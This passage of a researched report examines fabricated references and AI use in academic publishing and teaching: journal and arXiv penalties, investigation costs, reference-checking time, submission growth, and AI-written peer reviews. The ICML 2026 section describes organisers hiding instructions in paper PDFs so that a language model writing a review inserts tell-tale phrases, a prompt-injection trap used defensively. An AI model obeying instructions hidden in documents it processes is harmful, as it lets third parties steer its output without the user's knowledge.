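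In both cases the person who reported the problem had been falsely cited. Fabricated references are caught this way only when they name a real researcher who notices. Zhao's team found that authors named in fabricated references were 22.2% less likely than other cited authors to match a real researcher's profile, which leaves many of these references with no one to complain about them.

Editors disagree about whether one fabricated reference justifies retraction. In a commentary published with the *Lancet* letter, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of American medical journals, argue that it does, because authors accept responsibility for everything in a paper and the threat of retraction might make them check their references. Topaz would reserve retraction for papers whose conclusions depend on the fabricated works, such as the one with 18 fabricated references out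 of 30. Topaz thinks a public correction is more proportionate for papers with one or two incidental fabrications, which make up 91% of those the team found.

Bauchner and Rivara's deterrence argument would be stronger if editors found more of the fabrications. Even among the papers in this audit, publishers act on fewer than 2%, so an author has little reason to fear retraction. A retraction may also discredit sound results. Topaz's approach avoids that, but someone who knows the field has to judge what each reference was for.

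Cabanac wants publishers to post an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers of a possible problem, as soon as they learn of a fabricated reference, and then investigate and decide between correction and retraction. Springer Nature will correct a paper if the authors can document how the error arose, for example through a translation tool, and show that the rest of the paper is reliable. JCOM, a journal of science communication, retracts any article with fabricated references, but says this protects the scholarly record and is not a punishment.

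### Penalties for authors

In May 2026 arXiv announced one of the clearest penalties, a one-year ban for authors whose submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what a language model had produced. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computing section, wrote the announcement, which FlowingData (2026) reproduces. His examples of such evidence include fabricated references and a chatbot's remarks to the author left in the text. After the ban, authors must have a paper accepted by a reputable journal or conference before they can post it on arXiv.

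arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a somewhat milder practice to CERN Courier (2026). He said that arXiv imposes the peer-review condition in some cases, depending on the reason for the suspension, and typically lifts it after three such papers. arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection algorithm and through readers' complaints. Moderators must verify the evidence before imposing a penalty, and authors can appeal before the ban becomes final, according to TechSpot.

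Co-authors normally share the penalty if they agreed to the paper. For a collaboration of thousands, as in particle physics, arXiv would instead expect the group to identify and discipline the member who posted it. These exceptions matter because people sometimes add authors without telling them, and a ban on everyone listed would punish those victims too.

Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) quotes two research integrity specialists on arXiv's ban. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin welcomes it because she sees it as aimed mainly at paper mills. Zhao's estimates imply thousands of affected manuscripts each year, and Reese Richardson of Northwestern University doubts that arXiv can apply the ban to that many, because staff must judge every case and answer appeals. If arXiv pursues only a few, Richardson argues, the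 risk is too small to deter anyone.

Zhao's results support Richardson's doubt and count somewhat against Abalkina's description. Many papers contained a few fabrications each, which looks more like carelessness than mass production. On arXiv, the senior authors on affected papers had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 than comparable authors. Researchers with short publication records are therefore likely to receive many of the bans, and they may also find the peer-review condition hardest to meet.

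Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has also limited each author to two new submissions a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. The limit does not test whether papers are true, and co-authors can get around it by taking turns to submit. arXiv received 42,000 papers in October, up from 40,363 in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Dietterich says that arXiv is testing moderation tools based on language models but is far from using them.

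*人工智能虚构史料、伪造文献频现，多家期刊声明抵制* (岳, 2026) reports that several Chinese journals published new rules the same month. The history journal *Shilin* (史林) prohibits authors from using AI to invent sources and from citing AI-generated references they have not verified. *Science Technology and Engineering* (科学技术与工程) rejects a manuscript with fabricated references, or revokes its acceptance or retracts it if the editors find out later. It then bars all the authors involved from its society's journals for three to five years, or permanently in serious cases, and may report them to their employers and funders.

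| Journal, publisher or server | What happens to the manuscript | What happens to the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Sage, Taylor & Francis | Rejection or revision | No general ban announced |
| Springer Nature | Withdrawal of the submission | No general ban announced |
| *Review of International Political Economy* | Rejection | No resubmission of that work |
| *Lancet* journals | Rejection, even after initial acceptance | Possible contact with their institution |
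| arXiv | Rejection, or possible withdrawal after posting | One-year ban, then sometimes a peer-review condition |
| *Science Technology and Engineering* | Rejection, revoked acceptance or retraction | Ban of three to five years or for life, possible report to employers and funders |

The same fabricated reference can lead one publisher to send a polite query and another to bar the author from a group of journals, partly because editors view intent differently. PLOS, an open-access publisher, told Retraction Watch that it does not automatically treat a fabricated reference as misconduct, because misconduct involves intent, which the author's institution has to judge. *Science Technology and Engineering* classes any fabricated reference as serious misconduct.

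Its definition also covers faults that reference checkers don't look for. An author commits misconduct by deliberately attaching a false quotation or claim to a real source, by padding the reference list with works they have not read, or by citing a source directly when they have seen it only in someone else's paper. The research ethicist Mohammad Hosseini told Retraction Watch that inaccurate and biased citations to real works are a bigger problem than nonexistent ones, and that nobody can yet detect them reliably. Editors also have almost no way to prove that an author never read a cited work.

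## What the checking costs

Universities rarely record how much staff time AI cases take. UEA estimated that just finding out which of its 1,473 confirmed misconduct cases involved AI would take 245.5 hours, at ten minutes a file.

The best-documented burden of checking is staff time at Edinburgh Napier University's business school. In *The financial impact of AI on institutions through breaches of academic integrity*, Khaleel, Harte and Borthwick Saddler (2024) examined 2,075 misconduct cases since 2019 and found that a case with a viva took 56 minutes of academics' time and 106 minutes of administrators' time.

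### The price of one investigation

The 162 minutes run from the marker's first suspicion to the report written after the viva. Khaleel and colleagues priced academic time at £41.42 an hour and administrative time at £32.05, based on Scottish university pay. One case therefore costs

(56/60) × £41.42 + (106/60) × £32.05 = £38.66 + £56.62 = £95.28.

The reported figures for 1,000 cases are 2,697 hours and £95,181. The exact figures are 2,700 hours and about £95,280. The difference comes from rounding and an apparent error in the administrative hours.

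The figure of 56 minutes of academic time looks too low. A viva usually lasts 30 minutes, and both an academic and an academic integrity officer attend. The officer seems to be an academic too, since two of the study's authors hold that post and both are lecturers. The viva alone would then take 60 minutes of academic time, and somebody also has to find the evidence and write the report. Perhaps the study counted the officer's time as administrative. In that case the total of 162 minutes could still be right, and the cost would be only about £5 too low. But if the average includes cases that ended without a viva, a case with one takes longer than 162 minutes. The figure also leaves out appeals.

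The cases go back to 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and many had nothing to do with AI. This affects the cost of a single case little, since questioning a student takes about as long whatever the suspicion. But it matters much more for the study's national estimate of £12.4 million a year, which implies about 130,000 investigations at £95 each. The Guardian counted almost 7,000 proven AI cases in 2023–24. If universities uphold 70% of the AI cases they investigate, that means about 10,000 investigations, costing just under £1 million. The Guardian's count is incomplete because many universities did not record AI cases separately, but twice as many cases would still cost only about £2 million.

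The £95 is the value of time that staff would otherwise have spent on something else. As one reader, Jonathan Jackson, pointed out in a comment on the study, these cases cost universities no money unless they hire or pay extra staff. But if staff have no time to spare, students wait longer for a decision, as they did at Australian Catholic University.

### Investigating every flag

In the earlier example, a detector flagged 1,048 of 10,000 scripts, 88 of them wrongly. The next table shows the cost of investigating every flag at Edinburgh Napier's rates, for that batch and for one in which AI wrote only 1% of the scripts. The detector's error rates are the same in both.

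| | AI wrote 12% of scripts | AI wrote 1% of scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts flagged | 1,048 | 179 |
| Staff hours | 2,830 | 483 |
| Hours spent on innocent students | 238 | 267 |
| Staff cost | £99,900 | £17,100 |
| Staff hours per AI-written script flagged | 2.9 | 6.0 |

Where AI use is rare, the total is much smaller, but staff spend more than half their time on students who did nothing wrong.

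Investigating the first batch would take 2,830 hours, an average of 17 minutes for each of the 10,000 scripts. Reading a 3,000-word essay once takes about 13 minutes, according to a union email quoted in Times Higher Education's *Resisting the temptations of AI may be impossible for underpaid markers*. The university would therefore spend longer investigating than it would take to read every script once.

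Universities do not usually investigate on this scale. Imperial College London's *Academic misconduct cases involving the use of AI* lists 14 cases for 2024–25, which would take 38 hours at Edinburgh Napier's rate. But spending little time on investigations does not show that few students use AI, because markers can miss it. Markers in the University of Reading study flagged only four of 63 AI submissions, which left almost nothing to investigate.

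### Checking references

The time needed to check a reference is much less certain. CORA, a collection of teaching materials on research skills, has a reference-checking exercise designed to fit into the first five minutes of a class, but that isn't a measurement of how long checking takes. Janse van Rensburg (2025), in *AI-Powered Citation Auditing*, estimates without having timed anyone that a supervisor would need weeks or months to check 200 citations in a doctoral thesis. Even one 40-hour week would allow 12 minutes per citation, and two months would allow more than an hour and a half. Those times are plausible only if the supervisor also reads the sources. The estimate is used in the paper to show how much time its own software saves.

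The next table therefore uses assumed times: two minutes for a reference that turns up quickly, five for one that requires searching the journal's archive, and 15 for finding and reading the passage that should support a claim. Each essay has 20 references.

| Check | Minutes per reference (assumed) | One essay | Class of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether five of the works exist | 2 | 10 minutes | 17 hours |
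| Whether all 20 exist | 2 | 40 minutes | 67 hours |
| Whether all 20 exist, if all are hard to find | 5 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 167 hours |
| Whether all 20 support the text | 15 | 5 hours | 500 hours |

At Edinburgh Napier's academic rate, 67 hours is worth about £2,800 and 500 hours about £20,700. Fifteen minutes of a lecturer's time costs about £10, whereas *Understanding before verifying* (2026) estimates that software can check whether a source supports a claim for about one US cent.

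Software that only flags references still leaves people with a lot to check. Ali and Elawady cite the 9,000 references that GPTZero flagged at ICLR 2026. If each took five minutes, checking them once would take 750 hours. Senior reviewers and the program chairs each checked the flags, so the total may be closer to 1,500 hours, or a little over two hours for each of the 647 submissions known to have been rejected for fabricated references.

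### Why the author saves minutes and the checker spends hours

A chatbot can produce a reference in a second or two. A checker usually finds a real work on the first attempt, but has to complete every step of the search before concluding that a work does not exist.

The checker also doesn't know in advance which references are fabricated, so has to look up the genuine ones as well. If each lookup takes t minutes and a share s of the references are fabricated, the average time spent per fabrication found is

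t / s.

Zhao's group estimated that 0.27% of references in biomedical papers were fabricated in August 2025. At two minutes per lookup, an editor checking such papers by hand would spend, on average, more than 12 hours for each fabrication found. A teacher checking a student's list in which one reference in five is fabricated would spend ten minutes for each.

Authors who have read their sources could check references much faster, because they already know the sources exist, but a chatbot lets authors skip that reading. University of Michigan Library's *Fake It 'Til You Make It* describes two chemistry courses in which students wrote essays with chatbots and had to verify every reference the chatbots suggested. Of 456 references, 47% had at least one false detail, typically the year, issue or volume. Students often spent more than an hour checking references and combining the chatbot's text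 with their own, and some became less interested in using AI for later assignments.

Even after a library lecture and explicit instructions to correct the references, 49% of the final essays contained fabricated ones. Much of the time a chatbot saves may therefore come from skipping the checking. An author who skips a 40-minute check leaves it to the next reader. Three reviewers and an editor would spend 160 minutes between them if each did the full check, though in practice most don't.

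### What teachers report

Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026) questioned a representative sample of 545 American school teachers in April and May 2026. Of these teachers, 57% said AI made it harder to assess what students know, while 27% disagreed. The survey also found that 59% thought AI was eroding trust between teachers and students. Mallory Newall of Ipsos calls this "one of the biggest red flags in the data" in Michigan Public's *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet* (2026).

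In a survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, 71% of teachers said that students' use of AI had given them the extra burden of working out whether a student's work was their own (Education Week, 2025). But 55% said AI had given them more time to interact directly with students. The survey report, *Hand in hand*, shows that teachers who used AI less were more concerned about it.

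For *The AI Challenge*, Watson and Rainie (2026) surveyed 1,057 American academics in late 2025. One third had dealt with many integrity cases involving AI, and another 40% with a few. The sample was not random, and academics with strong views on AI may have been more likely to answer. Individual teachers also seem to do much of the work, since 87% had written AI rules for their own students but only 48% said their institution had written any.

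D2L, which sells a learning platform, publishes an annual survey with the consultancy Tyton Partners. D2L's *Instructor Workload* reports that AI had increased the workload of 38% of instructors and reduced it for 11%. Of those whose workload increased, 71% gave concerns about cheating as a reason, or about 27% of all instructors. In 2026, 55% of academics named cheating as a top challenge, up from 36% in 2024, according to D2L's *AI is here. Now what?* That is an increase of about half, though D2L calls it nearly a doubling.

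AI also saves teachers time on other tasks. In the Ipsos poll, 62% of teachers had used it for their work. Of these, 22% saved at least three hours a week, 34% saved one or two, and 43% saved less than an hour or nothing. The average saving is about 1.7 hours a week, if we take the middle of each range and assume six hours for those who saved more than five. Ipsos did not ask how long teachers spend working out who wrote an assignment, so the poll cannot show whether they gain or lose time overall. Kenney (2026) reports in *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'* that half of teachers in Britain said using AI had cut their workload and one in ten said it had increased it, but only a third said it had reduced their hours.

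eCampus News' *Faculty Workload can Drop with Daily AI Use* (2025) reports that 36% of instructors who used generative AI every day saw a marked decrease in their workload. The article takes this as a benefit of frequent use, but people who find a tool helpful are also more likely to use it every day.

### What the hours displace

For 404 Media's *Teachers Are Not OK*, a reporter asked teachers how AI had changed their work. Teachers unhappy with the change were probably more likely to reply, so the replies can't be used to estimate how common the problems are, but they do describe what checking takes time away from. Robert Gehl, a professor in Toronto who bans AI in his classes, says that enforcing the ban would take hours of detective work, followed by meetings with students, paperwork and disciplinary hearings. He would catch only a small share of cases and have less time for honest students.

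Teachers also lose time on work they never investigate. Jeffrey Fisher, who has between 100 and 140 students, believes he spends a lot of time writing feedback on papers that no student wrote. Another lecturer, Nathan Schmidt, no longer knew when to praise a student's wording, because a chatbot might have supplied it. Feedback on a chatbot's sentence takes the teacher as much effort as feedback on a student's own, but it is of little use to the student.

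Jha and Atif collected declarations of AI use from students every week. A student might write only that AI had helped with "idea generation and refinement". The lecturer then had to judge whether the work was right, and also whether the student had thought critically about the chatbot's answer or mostly copied it.

Some checks take much less time. Kate Conroy, who teaches English at a high school in Philadelphia, has taught the same books for years and recognises false quotations at once, though few markers know every source so well. She hands the essay back and asks the student to find the quotation in the book, which saves her the search. Ben Prytherch, a statistics professor, now has students write essays in class. This gives him more to grade, but he is more motivated to write detailed feedback because he knows the students wrote the work themselves.

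### Who pays

Salaried academics usually get no extra pay for an investigation, so they either work longer or do less of something else. In the Edinburgh Napier cases, administrators account for 65% of the time and 59% of the cost. At Heriot-Watt University, at least four staff attended each of 825 vivas for online and overseas courses in 2022–23. If each viva lasted 30 minutes, staff spent at least 1,650 hours attending them.

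Many university staff worked unpaid hours before they had AI to deal with. In a 2019 union survey of 1,568 part-time teaching staff in Britain, respondents had contracts for an average of 14.5 hours a week but estimated that they worked 26, according to Times Higher Education's *Casual academics 'work double the hours they are paid for'*. HR Leader reports that in a more recent Australian survey of over 11,500 university staff, 71% regularly worked beyond their paid hours. That survey covered working conditions in general, so AI may explain little of the figure.

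Markers paid by the word have the least room for extra checks. An older ABC report, *University of Melbourne staff doing unpaid work to give students feedback*, describes a science tutor whose pay assumed that he marked 4,000 words an hour. At that rate, he is paid for 45 minutes on a 3,000-word essay. Reading it once takes 13 minutes, and looking up 20 references takes 40 more at the assumed two minutes each, so he has worked eight unpaid minutes before writing a comment. The arts faculty paid for an hour per 2,000 words, which would leave 37 minutes for marking and feedback after the same reading and checks.

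Peer reviewers are usually unpaid. NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025. The affected papers that Stringhini and Blackburn checked had an average of 53 references. If every submission had that many, looking up each reference once, at two minutes each, would take about 38,000 hours. At Edinburgh Napier's academic rate, that would cost almost £1.6 million. If all three reviewers of each paper did the same check, it would take about 114,000 hours.

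The £95 per case does not include the accused student's time. If each innocent student spends ten hours finding drafts, preparing for the viva and attending it, the 88 wrongly flagged students in the example would lose 880 hours, nearly four times as many as staff spent on their cases. The ten hours are an assumption, and a student may well spend longer when the possible penalty is severe. Imperial College London upheld 12 AI cases in 2024–25. Three of the students received a mark of zero for the whole year, and one was expelled.

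Some students who are eventually cleared suffer far larger losses. The Australian nursing student missed out on a graduate job, and one month's wages from it would exceed the staff cost of a dozen Edinburgh Napier investigations. The client of the barristers' chambers No5 needed legal help to win an appeal, and Orion Newby had to go to court. Legal help can be the largest direct expense for an accused student, and many cannot afford it. Anxiety is harder to value in money, but it also takes up time. Ailsa Ostovitz, whose teacher had accused her of using AI, now spends time checking and rewriting her homework before she hands it in.

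This anxiety has created a market for AI detector scores. Times Higher Education's *Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy* describes their sale to students on open marketplaces. The article urges detector makers to stop the trade, but some students will want to pay to see their scores first as long as universities act on scores that students cannot see.

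## Whether the work can grow with the volume of AI text

The number of essays a university has to mark depends mainly on how many students it has. Chatbots have barely changed the number of essays, but they have increased the share that need a closer look. Reviewers and editors also have far more submitted manuscripts to handle, because AI makes manuscripts quicker to produce.

### More papers than reviewers can read

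NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, received about 800 in each of 2025 and 2026, according to its *Explaining the New Policies*, and its public list for 2027 has 1,665. ICLR grew even faster. Hiemstra (2026), an academic, reports about 60,000 submissions for ICLR 2027, more than in all the conference's earlier years combined.

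| Conference | Earlier submissions | Latest submissions | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 9,467 (2020) | 21,575 (2025) | 2.3 times |
| ICML | 6,538 (2023) | 24,661 (2026) | 3.8 times |
| CHI | 3,182 (2023) | 6,730 (2026) | 2.1 times |
| ICLR | about 20,000 (2026) | about 60,000 (2027) | 3.0 times |
| STOC | about 800 (2026) | 1,665 (2027) | 2.1 times |

The figures for ICML, a machine-learning conference, and CHI, a human-computer interaction conference, come from *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). Machine learning has also attracted more researchers, so AI does not explain all of this growth. But STOC's organisers blame AI tools for much of the pressure on their field, because people can now produce papers on important open problems without understanding them.

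In ICML 2026's main track, 17,310 reviewers wrote 90,822 reviews of 23,918 papers, or about five reviews per reviewer. At the same ratio, ICLR 2027 would need about 43,000 reviewers and 228,000 reviews. If each review takes four hours, that is about 910,000 hours of mostly unpaid work, not counting time spent looking up references.

More submissions also bring more authors who could in principle review each other's papers, but many of the new authors are not qualified. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) says that submissions to language-technology conferences are growing far faster than the capacity to review them. Of about 17,000 submissions in May 2026, 38% came from authors with no available publication record.

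Some journals already have too few reviewers to keep up with submissions. *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026) describes one that turned down a manuscript unread for this reason. Turner had reviewed 13 manuscripts for *PLOS Computational Biology* alone in the previous six months.

### Screening before a person reads

Reference checkers are cheap enough to run on every submission. Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of their tool, RefChecker, at about four US cents per paper. Checking all 21,575 NeurIPS submissions would cost less than $900, and checking those to ICLR 2027 would cost about $2,400.

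When software screens references, the main expense is checking the ones it flags. At ICLR 2026, GPTZero flagged about 9,000 references in roughly 20,000 submissions. At the same rate, the 2027 conference would have about 27,000 flags. Checking each flag once, at five minutes each, would take 2,250 hours, worth about £93,000 at Edinburgh Napier's academic rate. Those hours are only about 2% of the time needed to look up every reference by hand, assuming 53 references per paper and two minutes per lookup.

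Conferences could reduce this work by sending each flag to the author first. An author who cited a real source can usually answer with a link, so the chairs would check only the answers and the references nobody could defend. The total amount of work would still grow with the number of submissions, but authors would do more of it.

RefChecker tests only whether a cited work exists and has roughly the right authors, so it misses real works that don't support the claim they are cited for. At the earlier estimate of one US cent per claim, software could check one claim per reference against its source across all of NeurIPS for about $11,400. That price is also manageable, but the software is less accurate when the source is behind a paywall, and a person has to read the source before accusing anyone.

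Some conferences let authors check their papers with AI before submitting. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck et al., 2026) describes a tool that looks for technical errors, weak experiments and unclear writing. In a survey of authors at ICML, which had already offered the tool, 35.4% of respondents with theoretical results said it had found significant gaps that took over an hour to fix, and 31% of those with experimental results said it had prompted new experiments.

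Satisfied authors may have been more likely to answer, so these good results may not hold for authors in general. Authors who do not read their own papers are unlikely to act on the feedback. Reviewers cannot see the feedback, so a conference does not learn which authors ignored a serious warning.

### Reviews written by AI

Reviewers also use AI to cope with the volume. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that Pangram's detector classed 15,899 reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half of all reviews. Pangram sells the detector, but it classed none of the conference's 2022 reviews, which predate ChatGPT, as fully AI-generated. ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI for spelling and grammar, but warned that having a model write the whole review could break its code of ethics.

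ICLR papers had about four reviews each. If the AI-generated reviews were spread at random, about 61% of papers had at least one. Having several reviewers helps mainly because one may notice what another missed. AI-generated reviews weaken this advantage, because two reviewers who paste the same paper into the same chatbot may provide little more than one check.

ICML 2026 tried to catch reviewers who did this. It assigned each reviewer to one of two policies. The strict policy banned language models, and the looser one allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews, but not for judging papers. According to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), the organisers hid an instruction in each PDF telling a model to include two phrases in its review. They drew each paper's phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was very unlikely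 to use both by chance. They calculated a 1 in 10,000 risk of even one false flag among all the reviews under the strict policy, and a person checked every flagged review.

They caught 506 reviewers using AI after they had agreed not to, and removed 795 of their reviews. They also desk-rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. Those papers belonged to 398 of the reviewers, who had to review because they had submitted work. The rejections were unrelated to the quality of the papers and also affected coauthors who may have known nothing about the reviews.

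The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that some reviewers objected when NeurIPS used a similar method later in 2026. Sören Auer of Leibniz University Hannover argued that a trap that presumes bad faith damages the trust reviewing depends on. He also found that converting a PDF to a Word document made some of the hidden text visible, and he initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the instruction. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey thinks the method puts too much blame on reviewers and leaves the bigger problems of peer review unsolved.

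Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, says researchers overwhelmingly supported it because they were tired of reviews pasted from chatbots. The organisers could prevent mistakes like Auer's by telling reviewers in advance that the conference added the hidden text, but reviewers who wanted to break the rules would then know to remove it.

The hidden phrases exposed only a small part of the AI use. The organisers flagged about 1.5% of the 53,000 reviews under the strict policy. In an anonymous survey by Kim and colleagues, 22.5% of reviewers under that policy admitted using a model, and in a sample of reviews of strict-policy papers, Pangram classed only 52.2% as human-written. The true rate of rule-breaking is uncertain because Kim's team did not survey the reviewers whom ICML had caught, and Pangram may have flagged some reviews because of grammar checkers, which the rules allowed. Reviewers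 who broke the rules often blamed their workload, so more submissions per reviewer may well mean more AI-written reviews.

Kim and colleagues also ran a randomized trial to see whether the choice of policy affected decisions. They compared reviews of 940 papers that had at least one reviewer randomly assigned to each policy. The average scores differed by 0.002 points on a six-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.067 to 0.071.

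The trial could have missed an effect of AI use on scores, because the policies changed reviewers' behaviour only modestly. Pangram classed 48.2% of reviews as human-written under the strict policy and 35.4% under the looser one. If AI use raises a score by x points and affects only the additional 12.8% of reviews, the groups' average scores should differ by 0.128x. An effect of half a point would therefore produce a difference of only about 0.06 points, which the trial cannot exclude. Emi found higher scores in reviews with more AI involvement, but reviewers who rely on AI may be more lenient anyway.

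### Official AI reviewers and graders

Some venues now provide AI reviews openly. AAAI 2026, another AI conference, supplied them alongside human reviews, according to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026). The paper also cites a survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI reviews. TMLR, a machine-learning journal, announced in July 2026 that every submission would get one AI review, restricted to whether the work is sound.

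Human reviewers do not set a high standard for finding errors. Kim and colleagues mention an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews found a planted flaw, while GPT-4, now an old model, could find certain flaws.

AI reviewers are less dependable when they have to give a score. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports on a University of Auckland study of nearly 14,000 AI reviews of ICLR papers. The most consistent model gave the same score in ten repeated evaluations for only 56.5% of papers. This is a demanding test, and people would probably fail it too. But a paper near the cut-off could be accepted or rejected depending on which run the conference used. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) reports that AI tools for vetting research can also be misled.

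The economist Alex Imas, whose argument Emi summarises, points out that judging whether an AI review is any good takes as much effort as reviewing the paper. This is true of an overall verdict but less true of a specific criticism, since confirming that a given step in a proof fails is usually much quicker than finding the faulty step. AI reviews therefore save the most human time when they point to particular errors, which is a good reason to restrict them to soundness, as TMLR does.

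None of these experiments involved student essays, but the same problems apply if teachers let AI grade. Marina and colleagues write that professors already use AI to grade papers that students wrote with AI. A grading model that does not look up sources may give credit for a fabricated reference that looks right. If its marks also vary from run to run, a student with a low mark can fairly ask for a regrade. Teachers who stop reading essays also lose their knowledge of how each student writes, one of the few clues that software doesn't have.

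Editors can also make the errors they are supposed to catch. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* describes an editorial on academic freedom by the two coeditors and the deputy editor of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education*. At least nine of its 31 references cited nonexistent articles or gave the wrong journal or authors. The editorial also paraphrased a real article by Melanie Baak and others but credited a fabricated one.

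The publisher, Taylor & Francis, is investigating, and nobody has established whether the editors used AI. Nearly a third of the editorial's references are suspect, and Taylor & Francis would usually reject a submission with that many. But an editorial by a journal's own editors may not go through the same checks as other submissions, so this case is weak evidence of how well the journal checks those.

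### Limits on submissions

STOC's new rules are meant to reduce the number of papers and to make authors show that they understand their own work. Each author may appear on at most five submissions in 2027. The papers and the authors' names are public, and authors must also submit each paper to arXiv. Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose substantial use.

Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author, visible on screen, explains the results and the ideas behind the proofs. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* don't require reviewers to watch it, but let them reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. Watching every video once would take about 690 hours. If reviewers watch only when they have doubts, authors do most of the extra work.

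Submissions doubled despite the cap of five papers per author. The organisers had expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules, so the cap may still have kept the number down. It can directly affect only people who would otherwise submit more than five. ACL Rolling Review found that most people whose submissions came without a reviewer were submitting just one paper, and a per-author limit does not affect them.

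One proposal is to match the number of submissions to reviewing capacity. A submission would get a place if it named a qualified person who will review or help run the process, and the rest would enter a lottery for any remaining places.

| Venue | Limit per author | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| STOC 2027 | 5 papers | Public names and papers, video |
| ACL Rolling Review | 20 papers per cycle, at most 5 as first author | A qualified reviewer or chair for each paper, or a lottery |
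| CVPR 2027 (computer vision) | 25 papers | At most one paper on which no author qualifies as a reviewer |
| TMLR | Annual quota | From January 2027, an interview for some authors |

A reviewer can support at most two submissions to ACL Rolling Review and writes up to five reviews in return for each. The supply of reviews can therefore grow with the number of submissions, as long as authors can find qualified reviewers. ICML also requires authors to nominate a reviewer for each paper, and may reject all of a reviewer's papers if they neglect the job. But people who review only because they must may do it badly, and neither rule requires them to check references.

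The lottery is hard on newcomers, whose papers may be rejected without anyone reading them. ACL Rolling Review considered giving each newcomer one exempt submission, but concluded that these single submissions had caused the overload on its reviewers. It plans to offer newcomers mentors instead. Random rejection is crude, but it makes the shortage of reviewers visible, whereas a journal that takes in more papers than its reviewers can read may get careless reviews.

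TMLR is trying to find out which authors understand their papers. In August 2026 Nihar Shah, one of its editors-in-chief, invited authors to talk about ten submissions headed for desk rejection. 凤凰网 reports that one author withdrew the paper, one was too busy and one did not turn up. Shah discussed the other seven papers with their authors, asking about the problem, the notation and the claimed results, then about technical details. For three papers, the authors could not answer even the basic questions. The journal rejected all ten submissions.

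Shah chose papers that already looked bad, so these results cannot show how common such authors are. The interviews also took an editor's time, and he reached only seven papers during a two-week shift. TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) announces an automated version from January 2027. If a paper is selected, its authors will have to complete an interview with a system called greCAPTCHA before full review. The interview, like a student's viva, cannot show who wrote the work, and an author who fully understands a paper may still have left a fabricated reference in it.

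Penalties give authors a reason to look for such references themselves. ICLR desk-rejects papers that use AI extensively without disclosing it, as well as those with confirmed fabrications. Whether the threat works depends largely on how often it is carried out. Suppose an unchecked list contains a fabrication with probability f, someone catches it with probability d, and the author then loses L hours of work. Checking the list, which takes c hours, saves the author time on average if

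f × d × L > c.

If we assume a 5% chance of a fabrication, a loss of 200 hours and 53 references at two minutes each, checking by hand is worth the author's time only if d is above about 18%. Publishers had acted on fewer than 2% of the affected papers in the *Lancet* audit, far below that threshold. But if software cuts the author's check to five minutes, it is worthwhile once d is above about 0.8%. Giving authors a good free reference checker may therefore do as much as harsher penalties.

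### Changing the assignment

Teachers, unlike editors, can set tasks that are easier to check. The University of Sydney lecturer whose students had submitted false quotations now recommends asking students to link each online source to its DOI or library record. Students then often notice bad references themselves, and markers can open the source at once. The lecturer also suggests giving marks for showing that a source supports a claim, rather than for correct formatting. This tests directly for unsupported citations, which most reference checkers miss, and markers don't have to decide whether AI was involved.

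Reading the sources still takes time. The previous section's example assumed 15 minutes to find and read the passage behind one reference. If the student supplies a link and the exact passage, three minutes may be enough, so a marker could check five references in 15 minutes. The approach works less well for a thesis with 100 sources, which would take five hours at that rate.

Marina and colleagues collect other suggestions, including weekly milestones, short and very specific tasks, and two-version essays, where the student writes one version without AI, revises it with AI and comments on the AI's mistakes. They offer classroom examples rather than trial results. Some of the suggestions no longer work well. A chatbot that can search the web can answer questions about recent news, and a current model can easily follow a rule that students must use exactly ten words from a list of 20. A student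 can also have a model write the version meant to be written without AI.

Supervised writing and routine vivas are harder to evade. The next table gives their estimated cost for a class of 100 at Edinburgh Napier's academic rate of £41.42 an hour. The times are assumed, except in the last row, which uses the university's measured time and its separate rate for administrators.

| Check | Staff time per student | Cost per student |
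|---|---|---|
| Two-hour supervised essay, two invigilators for the class | 2.4 minutes | £1.66 |
| Ten-minute viva, one examiner | 10 minutes | £6.90 |
| Five linked references, checked against their sources | 15 minutes | £10.36 |
| Ten-minute viva, two examiners, plus five minutes of notes | 25 minutes | £17.26 |
| Misconduct investigation with a viva | 162 minutes | £95.28 |

The supervised essay looks cheapest partly because the estimate leaves out the room, computers and arrangements for disabled students. It also cannot test whether a student can find and read sources over three weeks. A teacher who wants to assess research as well as writing could set a longer essay and question students about it.

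Giving everyone a short viva can cost less than investigating only those a detector flags. In the earlier example, a detector flagged 1,048 of 10,000 scripts, and investigating them all cost £99,900. A ten-minute viva with one examiner for each script would cost £69,000. Where AI wrote only 1% of the scripts, the investigations cost £17,100, and vivas for everyone would cost about four times as much. With two examiners, vivas for everyone would cost more than the investigations in either case.

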